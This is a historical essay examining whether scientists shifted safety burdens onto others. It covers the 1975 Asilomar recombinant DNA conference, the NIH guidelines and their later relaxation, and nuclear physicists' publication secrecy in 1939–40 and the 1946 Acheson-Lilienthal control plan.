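The lightest grade is for experiments that join DNA from two kinds of bacteria that already swap genes in the gut or the soil, because these experiments are probably not making anything new. The exemption is limited because, as Cohen explained in *The Manipulation of Genes*, even rather similar species do not ordinarily exchange chromosomal genes, although plasmids sometimes carry a short piece across. Berg was relaxed about the simplest case and told Discover that anyone could put *E. coli* genes into *E. coli* at the kitchen sink.

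DNA from warm-blooded animals got a higher risk grade than DNA from frogs and flies because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The reason is plausible, but the lower grade also helped the researchers who had already cloned frog and fruit-fly DNA. The eukaryote panel had placed their shotgun experiments in its top risk class, but the final statement rated them low risk. Brenner was the only one of the statement's five authors who had also sat on that panel.

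### The vote

The participants received the draft on the last morning, with a noon deadline. The organisers had not planned to hold a vote, and one of them later admitted that they had expected to lose it. Brenner proposed a show of hands on the sentence saying that work should proceed with safeguards, and nearly everyone voted in favour. Several more votes followed. The last was on whether to accept the whole document as a provisional statement, and observers counted four or five hands against.

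Fredrickson identifies five opponents: Watson, Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and two phage researchers, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Four of the five had made their careers with bacteria, plasmids or phages. The group is too small to prove anything, and some scientists at the time objected on principle to any limit on research. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

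The near-unanimous vote is also weak evidence that people agreed with particular grades. Anderson later said he voted in favour because he had not had time to consider the issues and so could not be completely negative. Cohen recalled that people with contrary views were afraid to express them. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who wanted more caution, complained that the published report differed in several significant respects from the draft the participants had voted on.

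### The plasmid panel's complaint

Some of the angriest opposition came from the plasmid panel. In an interview that Grace quotes, Falkow said that the organisers had overlooked much of the panel's work and had put the strictest prohibitions on people who studied microorganisms. Yi adds that Falkow thought virologists' interests had heavily influenced the discussions, and that Cohen remembered plasmid biology as a marginal field at the time. The panel's chairman, Richard Novick, asked the organisers to publish its report in full. They refused because it might look like a minority report, and they feared that someone else would take over the decision if scientists seemed divided.

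The published grades partly support Falkow's complaint. The word "high" appears only beside experiments with bacteria, and toxin genes stayed in the deferred class. Animal-virus experiments, which the 1974 letter had stopped as a group, could now resume at moderate risk. But bacterial geneticists also received the lightest grade. Moving genes between bacteria that already exchanged them required little more than a lab coat and a plugged pipette. The severe limits fell mainly on work with pathogens and toxins, where the hazard was much less speculative than elsewhere, because a disease-causing bacterium that resists a useful antibiotic is dangerous whether or not the fears about hidden tumour viruses are justified.

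The complaint also deserves somewhat less weight. The panel had recommended strict rules for its own field, and Falkow revised the plasmid section after the conference and sent it to Berg for the final version. Cohen's university, Stanford, also had money at stake. It had applied for a patent on his and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium, although Cohen said he would not profit from it personally.

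### "A shade comes over your eyes"

Several of the main participants said that scientists judged their own experiments too kindly. Berg wrote in 2008 that colleagues had often acknowledged "the risks in others' experiments but not in their own". In an earlier interview he called people "very self-serving" and said that each wanted to draw a circle round his or her own work and declare it pure. Watson said the working rule at Asilomar was that one's own experimental system was safe, but that there was no reason to assume a neighbour's was. Singer thought that younger scientists were more willing than their elders to raise broad social questions, except for those whose own research was under discussion.

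Pollack said that "a shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work", and he believed that if he had needed Berg's technique, he would have found a reason not to worry about it. He attributed his decision to speak up more to his position at Cold Spring Harbor, where he saw the new methods up close without having to use them, than to any superior ethics.

These admissions carry weight because the speakers were describing their own community and, in Pollack's case, himself. But they are recollections of how people talked, and people who defend their work in a heated meeting may still write a strict rule for it, as two of the three panels did.

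### Where the authors' own work fell

The five scientists who wrote the statement had the most control over the final grades, so their own research is the best place to look for favouritism. Berg's postponed experiment, which would have put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, was graded moderate risk and required weakened bacteria that were not yet available. Baltimore studied RNA viruses at a cancer research centre, and putting their genes into bacteria would have received the same grade. The conference programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists Brenner as a speaker on problems that biologists could solve by joining DNA from cells to plasmids. Such experiments were graded low or moderate risk, depending on the species.

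The other two are harder to place. Singer headed a section that studied the enzymes of DNA and RNA, a subject with no grade of its own. Roblin was a professor of microbiology who also worked in a hospital's infectious disease unit. Cloning DNA from dangerous pathogens there would have fallen in the deferred class, but his post alone does not show what experiments he had in mind.

Berg and Baltimore worked on animal viruses, and the authors graded this kind of work as riskier than a good deal of plasmid work. If they had simply protected themselves, they would have given animal viruses the lightest grade. They could have argued for a lighter grade, because scientists at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, had reviewed the evidence on known viruses and found nothing to show that any of them had caused a human cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with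 SV40, with no sign of a change in cancer rates.

A defender of the self-interest explanation has two replies. First, a grade does not show how much a laboratory had to change. Virologists already had the Cancer Institute's guidelines for tumour viruses, and those who followed them presumably had fewer changes to make than a plasmid laboratory that had never needed a negative-pressure room. Second, none of the five authors was a plasmid specialist, and the only "high" grades went to bacterial work. Both points are fair and may explain some of the plasmid panel's resentment, but neither explains why the authors would require Berg to wait for bacteria that did not yet exist, while others could immediately move genes between bacteria that exchange them naturally.

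### Did scientists know their own systems best?

A more charitable reading of what Berg and Watson described is that researchers knew their own experiments best. Someone who has grown one strain for ten years knows how weak it is, but knows almost nothing about the strain in the next lab. If all the experiments were safe, researchers would judge their own correctly and overestimate the danger of their neighbours'. Most scientists now agree that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe, so this reading can't be dismissed.

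Grace considers this explanation and doubts it, because experts who differed only in their information should have been able to settle the matter quickly by talking. That is a lot to expect of a conference lasting three and a half days. According to Fredrickson, the virologists, plasmid researchers, phage researchers and cell biologists each had their own techniques and jargon, and the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the plasmid panel's calculations. Their failure to agree is therefore weak evidence of bias.

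People who understood an experiment but had no need to do it provide a better test. They should have been calm if confidence came from knowledge, and worried if it came from having a stake in the work. Pollack was one of them, and he was worried. Lewis had both the knowledge and a stake, but knowing his own viruses well had made him more afraid of them. They were hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus, and he hesitated to share them with other laboratories unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson threatened to force him to hand them over.

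Scientists' knowledge of their own systems was also the wrong kind for judging what would happen if an organism escaped. Many of the newcomers were biochemists who, according to the National Library of Medicine, treated viruses and recombinants more like chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions. Berg and colleagues admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and that molecular biologists did not usually do experiments to find out. They would have to work with specialists in bacterial infection and ecology. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had already begun such tests and told the conference that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Two years later, participants at a meeting in Falmouth concluded that there was no serious hazard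 of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. Because laboratories around the world used this strain, the finding made scientists' own experiments and their neighbours' look safer.

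## Leaving subjects off the agenda and handing safety work to others: the recombinant DNA guidelines

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference graded experiments. They also decided which dangers the participants would discuss and whom to invite, and they wrote rules that depended on weakened bacteria nobody had yet made. These other choices are harder to see than the grades, but they affected who carried the burden of safety.

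### Biological weapons and human genetic engineering

As Grace notes, the organisers explicitly excluded the military use of recombinant DNA and the genetic engineering of human beings. People were already arguing about human genetic engineering. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), drawing on Lear's book, recounts that when Berg described his planned experiments at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people debated until midnight whether anyone should do such work. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards but got no chance to. Shortly before Asilomar, a man in Wisconsin wrote to remind him that scientists themselves had urged the public to discuss the ethics of genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, quotes that letter and traces how attention moved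 after the conference to regulation and the escape of dangerous microbes.

There were practical reasons for a narrow agenda. The participants had three and a half days to decide whether to end a moratorium, and Baltimore warned them on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Governments also seemed to have dealt with weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention, as Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. That treaty came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

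Any trust in the treaty was misplaced, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret bioweapons programme. Cobb writes that the members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have raised the subject, but he was not there. A debate at Asilomar probably would not have slowed the Soviet programme. Still, leaving biological weapons off the agenda meant that nobody had to consider rules on, for example, sharing strains with military laboratories, although the participants included staff of Los Alamos and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research.

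Susan Wright, a historian of the period, thinks the organisers had to exclude these questions. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she calls the conference "an inherently political event", meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. The dates fit her account, since NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974, more than four months before the conference. They also fit a more innocent one, since Berg's committee had openly asked for both the advisory committee and the conference in its letter that July.

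The organisers had only postponed the subject of human genetic engineering, which came up again within a few years. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, and NIH penalised him through his grants. By 1985 a working group of the same advisory committee had written guidance for reviewing gene therapy proposals. LeRoy Walters, the ethicist who chaired that group, recounts both events in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. *Dealing With Experts*, by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, raised the question of who decides when a human difference becomes a genetic "defect". A committee that reviews one treatment at a time is unlikely to settle that question.

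Nobody debated money either. Berg was horrified to learn of Stanford's patent application a few weeks before the conference. Cobb argues that if the other participants had known about it, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick.

A danger left off the agenda gets no grade, so it places no burden on the researchers. Anyone worried about it has to start again somewhere else, usually with less expertise and no deadline for a decision.

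### Who was invited

Almost everyone on Berg's invitation list was a molecular biologist. The list included a few people who worked on animal disease, crops or laboratory safety, but nobody from a department of ecology or epidemiology. Kourilsky, one of the phage researchers who voted against the final statement, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". Anderson, the British bacteriologist, later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad", because hardly any had handled organisms that cause disease.

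Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who wrote a history of the controversy, criticised the selection of participants, the limits on discussion, the lack of public participation and the organisers' control of dissent. According to Fredrickson's summary, Krimsky proposed that the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate people in infectious disease and immunology, approached environmental groups, and included people concerned with safety at work. Krimsky admitted that opening the process this way risked losing control of the issues.

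Science for the People said in an open letter to the conference that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. Participants received copies of the letter on the third day but never formally discussed it. Berg had earlier invited one of the signatories, Jonathan Beckwith, but he did not come.

That evening the lawyer Alexander Capron told the participants much the same thing: "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." He also recalls the lawyers warning that if the scientists were careless, people less well informed and less sympathetic to their enthusiasm would step in (Michigan Public, 2025). The warning seems to have influenced the scientists more than the criticism did. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' talks strengthened the scientists' resolve to unite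 and finish the job themselves.

A fiftieth-anniversary meeting at the same site in February 2025 took the opposite approach. Its organisers brought together 300 people from six continents, including activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous groups. The participants could not agree on a position for any of the five themes and instead issued 27 separate statements, each of which needed support from only 10% of those attending. They said little about gain-of-function research, which the organisers had highlighted, and did not debate human genetic engineering. Cobb, who took part, attributes these gaps to the way the discussions developed. The comparison supports Krimsky's worry about control, and it shows that a meeting can invite a wide range of people and still leave important subjects out. But Krimsky's more modest proposal, to invite more specialists in infectious disease,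 would hardly have stopped the 1975 meeting from reaching a decision.

### Roy Curtiss's bacterium

Many of the experiments graded in 1975 had to use weakened bacteria. Brenner led a session at Asilomar on this idea, which the participants called biological containment. A microbe that got past the gloves and airlocks would not survive outside the laboratory.

Curtiss, the Alabama geneticist who had circulated the 16-page memorandum, proposed turning the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a mutant that would quickly self-destruct if it escaped. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that he volunteered to make it himself. In May 1975 NIH's advisory committee reviewed a plan to pay contractors to build and test such organisms. Curtiss applied for a patent on his strains on 27 September 1976, 19 months after the conference. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, a review of biological safety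 systems, dates his best-known strain, chi1776, to 1977 and describes it as the first *E. coli* built to depend on added nutrients as a safety measure.

The *E. coli* strain chi1776 cannot make diaminopimelic acid, which it needs for its cell wall, or thymine, which it needs for its DNA. Researchers add both to the culture, but a bacterium that escapes into someone's gut cannot get enough of them to grow. Other mutations make the strain sensitive to bile, ultraviolet light and osmotic stress. It did not survive passage through the gut of germ-free rats, according to *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization with Non-Laboratory-Adapted Commensal E. coli Strain HS*. This is a demanding test because germ-free rats have no other microbes to crowd out a weak strain.

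The same fragility made chi1776 awkward to use. A related strain, DP50, grew better in the laboratory but was less safe. When researchers gave germ-free animals more than ten million DP50 cells, some of the bacteria regained the ability to make diaminopimelic acid and settled in the gut permanently. Laboratories, including some in industry, used chi1776 for a time, then dropped it for strains that were easier to work with, as *Safety by design* recounts.

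The 1975 statement set a requirement that bacterial geneticists then had to meet, which appears to shift the burden to them, although the plasmid panel, including Curtiss, had itself recommended crippled plasmids. Phage researchers thought the panel had overemphasized plasmids, and they evidently considered it worth some effort to supply an approved carrier, because they stayed up late that night designing a safer phage on paper.

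The arrangement was also efficient. A bacterial geneticist could build a disabled strain far more easily than a virologist could, and every laboratory could then use it. NIH planned to pay for the work with public money, so Curtiss's colleagues would not have to. Researchers who needed the strain, including Berg, had to delay their work.

### The guidelines of June 1976

NIH's advisory committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) describes how the permanent ones were written. Hogness, the fruit-fly researcher, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the first draft. The full committee produced its own version at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July. Many people wrote in to object, some because they thought this version too strict but most because they thought it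 too lax, and 48 biologists signed a petition against it. The committee appointed a new subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter, to write a third draft. In December the full committee compared all three drafts line by line and voted on each item. The result was stricter than the July version.

The draft became stricter because colleagues complained, whereas drafts should get weaker over time if authors write whatever rules their colleagues will accept. The episode fits the self-interest explanation better, since a committee made up mainly of biomedical researchers wrote a lenient rule and tightened it when others objected. But many of the objectors were also biologists, and a stricter rule could restrict their own experiments.

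NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, required weakened organisms for some experiments, and banned others, along with any deliberate release into the environment. They bound only researchers whose work NIH supported, although NIH hoped everyone else would follow them. NIH admitted that confidence in the rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

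### Companies outside the rules

Private companies did not depend on federal grants, so the guidelines did not bind them. This gap did not require anyone to argue that industry was safer. It was large, because commercial work soon accounted for 95% or more of all use of recombinant DNA (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

Companies mostly behaved as if the rules applied to them. Abbott planned to use Curtiss's strain in some of its first experiments, and its head of antibiotics research said he would much rather work with recombinant DNA than with a known infectious agent. His remarks appear with Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*. Around 1980 Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to NIH's advisory committee, which also drew up safety standards for large-scale production. The committee had to decide whether to meet in private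 to protect the companies' trade secrets. Fredrickson later said he was pleased that the committee's involvement had helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory. That may explain why the companies cooperated, and it suggests that voluntary compliance depended on the committee being useful to them.

### A citizens' review in Cambridge

Local government closed part of the gap. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and in February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the plans in the classified section of the *Cambridge Chronicle*. The notice said Harvard would "renovate" some laboratory space and did not explicitly mention recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected, a newspaper picked up the story, and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university. After heated hearings that summer, the city council imposed a three-month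 moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a nun, an engineer and Krimsky.

The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between Baltimore and a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and heard more than 100 hours of testimony, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine profile of Berg. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead under NIH's guidelines, with added requirements. These included having laboratory technicians on the committees overseeing the research and safety training for everyone doing it, according to the National Library of Medicine. Board members wrote that the possible loss of research funds or of qualified researchers "was never an issue in the deliberations", according to Scheffler.

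The citizen board's review is a useful check on the scientists' own rules. If self-interest had badly distorted those rules, people with no research at stake should have wanted something very different after months of study. The board kept the basic scheme and added protection for the technicians, who had been absent from Asilomar and whose working conditions Science for the People had been investigating at MIT. The check isn't fully independent, because the board started from NIH's text and scientists gave much of the testimony. Still, the board's additions suggest that the scientists had overlooked the technicians more than they had misjudged the hazard.

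Cambridge's rules also covered companies. In June 1982 a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink while the firm was negotiating with the city over a pilot plant. The company's president then had to sample sewer water and answer officials' questions. Biotechnology firms stayed anyway, and by 2024 some ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports Scheffler's explanation that regulation gave lenders and developers the certainty they needed to invest in laboratories. Berg had raced around the country trying to prevent such local rules, which he called "pre-emptive strikes", but his fears proved exaggerated, at least in Boston.

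### Did self-regulation win the public's trust?

By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. None became law. The conference had not reassured everyone, and historians still disagree about its longer-term effect. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is a model of scientific self-regulation that may secure acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust. The model has been attractive, and in 2017 AI researchers met at the same site to write the Asilomar AI Principles. Walters argues the opposite in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, saying that scientists who raised safety questions before any harm had occurred gave people more reason to believe them later. He served three terms on NIH's committee, so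 he is not a neutral judge. Both claims are hard to test because nobody knows how much people would have trusted biologists who had said nothing.

### Why the rules were relaxed

NIH greatly eased the requirements for *E. coli* K-12 in guidelines issued around the start of 1979. A year later it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Most work with K-12 is now exempt, as UC Riverside's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines Guidance* explains.

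Some of the arguments for relaxation were weak. In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter saying that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. Even if 250 independent studies cause no harm, the chance of harm in each could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers had also done these studies under the precautions whose value was in dispute. The tests of K-12 in the human gut and the findings of the 1977 Falmouth meeting were much better evidence.

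Curtiss's change of mind also suggests learning. He had advocated tighter restrictions but came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless, according to the National Library of Medicine. In May 1977 he wrote to Maxine Singer that excluding experiments with no risk would remove 75% of the paperwork. Curtiss stood to save time like everyone else, but he had also applied for a patent on strains that laboratories needed mainly because the rules were strict, so looser rules would reduce demand for his own invention.

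The timing of the changes is harder to interpret, because scientists could have acted this way whether they had learned that the hazard was small or were strict only while Congress was watching. NIH did not relax the guidelines substantially until more than a year after Falmouth. Walters blames the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, and thinks the prospect of legislation may have slowed things further. After Kennedy withdrew support for his bill, NIH loosened the restrictions within months.

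The next proposals look more self-interested. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported abolishing the advisory committee and making the guidelines voluntary, just as the biotechnology industry was starting to grow quickly. Genentech's shares doubled on their first day of trading, in October 1980. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman, a former congressman, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which suggests that American lobbying was not the main cause, although scientists everywhere had similar reasons to want fewer restrictions.

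### Was the safety work wasted?

Walters judged that recombinant DNA research had turned out to pose no unique dangers. Some experiments can still be harmful, such as those involving a toxin gene, but for most experiments with K-12 the hazard seems to have been close to zero. The burden ratio is then uninformative, because a harm that hardly exists can't be meaningfully divided into shares, and nearly all the burden was excess, whoever carried it.

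Fredrickson thought any fair judgement of Asilomar should ignore this hindsight. In 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the risk. Walters puts the total delay to research at two or three years at most, which was reasonable in exchange for protection against a possible epidemic. Some of the work also proved useful for other reasons. Grace concludes that most of the precautions had value only if the danger was real, but makes an exception for better physical containment, which also protects people from ordinary germs. Curtiss's method should be another exception, because researchers still build microbes that depend on added nutrients, and in a growing number of studies so few escape this dependence that tests cannot detect them.

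A stronger criticism is that the biologists should have done more tests of ordinary K-12 before developing a disabled strain. Anderson and Smith published their tests of ordinary K-12 in June 1975, more than a year before Curtiss applied for his patent. Their two small studies could not show what K-12 would do with every kind of foreign DNA, but more tests of this kind, early on, might have shown that most experiments did not need a disabled strain. Specialists in infectious disease were best able to design such tests, and Berg had invited very few of them.

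## Locating the danger in materials instead of research: nuclear physics

Before the biologists' moratorium of 1974, scientists had last tried to police themselves in this way in 1939, according to Time's *Doomsday*. That year a few nuclear physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. The physicists who made the request had to withhold their own results too, and they lost credit for their discoveries.

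In 1946 a board of American consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, treated uranium and the plants that turn it into bomb material as the danger. Their plan would have left nearly all research free and placed most of the burden on mining countries, industry and national governments.

### Szilard's proposal

In December 1938 scientists found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If each split also frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes Szilard's 1935 proposal that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable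 and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. By mid-March experiments at Columbia had given both men evidence that fission releases neutrons. A few days after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller pressed Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers.

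Szilard and his friends then sent their plan to other laboratories. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, which would record the date to protect each author's claim to have been first, but would delay printing until it was clear that no harm would follow. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

Most of the people they approached agreed. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could build such a bomb or keep the important results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate also joined. He edited the *Physical Review*, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

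### Why the French published

The plan still depended on the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, the only one besides Columbia then doing this kind of experiment. The group had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons in March. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie about secrecy in February, saying that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

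The cable finally came at the end of March. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that those results were harmless and that the Washington group had since joined the plan. The French decided to publish anyway. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5).

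Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributed the French refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* sent before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who had the cables and the French team's recollections, attributes it instead to a press release that wrongly implied the Washington group had made the French discovery first. In both accounts, the French thought American results were already coming out.

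Joliot-Curie's team had other reasons too. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They expected industrial nuclear power sooner, and the money they needed to develop it would be harder to get if a rival published first.

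The French were protecting their own interests, but they were also right that a pact can't work if one capable laboratory defects. After reading the French team's April paper, scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments about uranium, and official research began in both countries. Once the French had defected, Columbia also gave up on secrecy and released its papers.

### Breit's committee

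When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, which was still neutral, publication continued almost as before. Szilard asked the government's uranium committee to act, but the only response, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

He was already persuading colleagues one at a time. By early June they had held back at least four important pieces of work:

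| Withheld work | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| Szilard's paper on reactors | It concluded that a working reactor was a strong possibility |
| Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis | It dealt with how uranium absorbs neutrons |
| Anderson and Fermi's measurements on carbon | They showed that carbon was suitable for use in a reactor |
| Louis Turner's paper on uranium | It predicted that reactors would make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium |

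Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step towards plutonium. They hadn't realised that their work was related to fission. Scientists from as far away as Britain protested. The episode shows how a rule about which research to restrict can fail through ignorance, since nobody had told researchers in a neighbouring specialty that their results were dangerous.

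By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed to the National Research Council that a committee control publication in American journals, and he became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. He wrote to the journals' editors, who agreed to send him any paper that touched on fission. His committee passed the papers round by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks physicists had brought all American fission research under censorship without government help.

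The war was the main difference between April 1939, when the plan failed, and June 1940. At both times the field was small and a few editors controlled publication. But by June 1940 the French army was collapsing, and American physicists agreed on who the enemy was. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

### Who paid for the secrecy

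This case counts against the thesis that scientists shift the burden of safety to other fields. Szilard withheld his own paper first. Anderson gave up publishing a thesis that was already in proof, and Fermi kept quiet about the carbon measurements even though he thought the request absurd. Szilard also saw that secrecy would be hardest on physicists at the start of their careers, and he tried to ease their burden. He wrote that those who had not yet made a name should not have to make this sacrifice without compensation, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries.

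The rule restricted publication but not experiments, so the physicists who made it could continue their research and read each other's results. Szilard argued in 1939 that if Columbia stopped publishing, the French would have to do the same, because otherwise Columbia would see their results and they would see none of Columbia's. Secrecy also kept useful results from allies. French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 favoured a much rarer material than carbon for reactors, and the British followed their lead, though the carbon measurements might have changed their minds.

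Publishing the American figure for carbon might also have changed the minds of German scientists, who wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work. Weart thinks this could conceivably have altered the course of the war. Nobody can know whether it would have, but the physicists had at least withheld an important result.

### The sorting of 1946

After the war, the United States had to decide what kind of international control of atomic energy to propose at the United Nations. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants to study the question. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, which also included Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published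 *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that March, and it became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The report is an imperfect example of a field writing its own rules, because only one of the five consultants was a physicist, although they consulted many others.

The consultants had first looked for a way to let countries develop atomic energy under inspection. They gave this up because peaceful and military programmes use many of the same processes, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked.

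Instead, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous activities itself. They counted an activity as dangerous if it could solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb, which were getting raw materials, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and turning these into a weapon. If only the Authority were allowed to mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a warning sign, whatever its owner said it was for.

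| Activity | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only |
| Making and extracting plutonium | The Authority only |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Power reactors with "denatured" fuel | Nations and companies, under licence and some supervision |
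| Small research reactors with "denatured" fuel | Nations and research institutions, under licence and minimal inspection |
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and technology | Anyone |
| All other research | Nations and private bodies |

Barnard and colleagues did not expect this line to stay fixed. The Authority would do its own research, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made a safe activity dangerous.

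### The claim about denatured fuel

Part of the "safe" category depended on denaturing reactor fuel, which meant mixing it with another material so that it would still work in a power station but not readily in a bomb. Reversing the process would take a large and skilled effort. The consultants thought that, if denaturing worked, about half of all atomic power could be open to nations and companies.

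They warned that later developments might change their assessment, but much of the public thought denaturing solved the problem. On 9 April, the Department of State (1946) released a statement on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in which twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, tried to correct this belief. They said that denaturing could not provide adequate safety on its own, and that nobody should count on it for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no plant existed to undo it. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to negotiate at the United Nations, also told the delegates that the public overestimated denaturing. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, found that the principle had still not been demonstrated in practice.

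The failure of this promise would have hurt industry more than researchers. Without denatured fuel, the case for leaving large power reactors in national or private hands was much weaker. Research reactors were less of a worry because they held and produced little dangerous material, and most other research didn't depend on denatured fuel.

### Who would have carried the burden

Mining would have changed most. The Authority would have owned or leased the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and sent geologists to search for more. None of the consultants came from a mining company, and all five were American, so other countries with uranium had no say in the plan. The consultants asked how to compensate owners, which suggests they had some concern about the cost, but they left the answer to later negotiations.

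Once Baruch took over, mining executives told him that international management would upset wages and workers, and his own mining engineer doubted that anyone could keep control of all the sources of uranium. Baruch replaced ownership of deposits with a vaguer "dominion", which could take different forms in different places. The mining industry, which had access to him, got a lighter burden, and this had little to do with any new evidence about the hazard.

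National governments would have lost the right to make bombs or bomb material. This was an enormous concession for the United States, the only country that had bombs, but the Authority would start with raw materials, then take over production and finally weapons. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Other countries would therefore have to open their territory to surveys while the Americans still had a monopoly.

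Researchers outside weapons work would have carried very little of the burden, and they could expect new reactors, a supply of radioactive materials and jobs in the Authority's laboratories. Under an inspection system, by contrast, officials would have checked their whereabouts.

### Did the line follow the hazard?

The best defence of the plan is that materials were the bottleneck. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was no use without it. A country that knew all the physics still needed ore and huge factories, which are hard to hide. Controls on knowledge would have worked poorly because, as the consultants noted, competent scientists around the world already knew the main findings. Controlling a limited number of mines and plants was also far cheaper than watching every laboratory, so the plan fits the idea of giving the task to the least-cost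 avoider.

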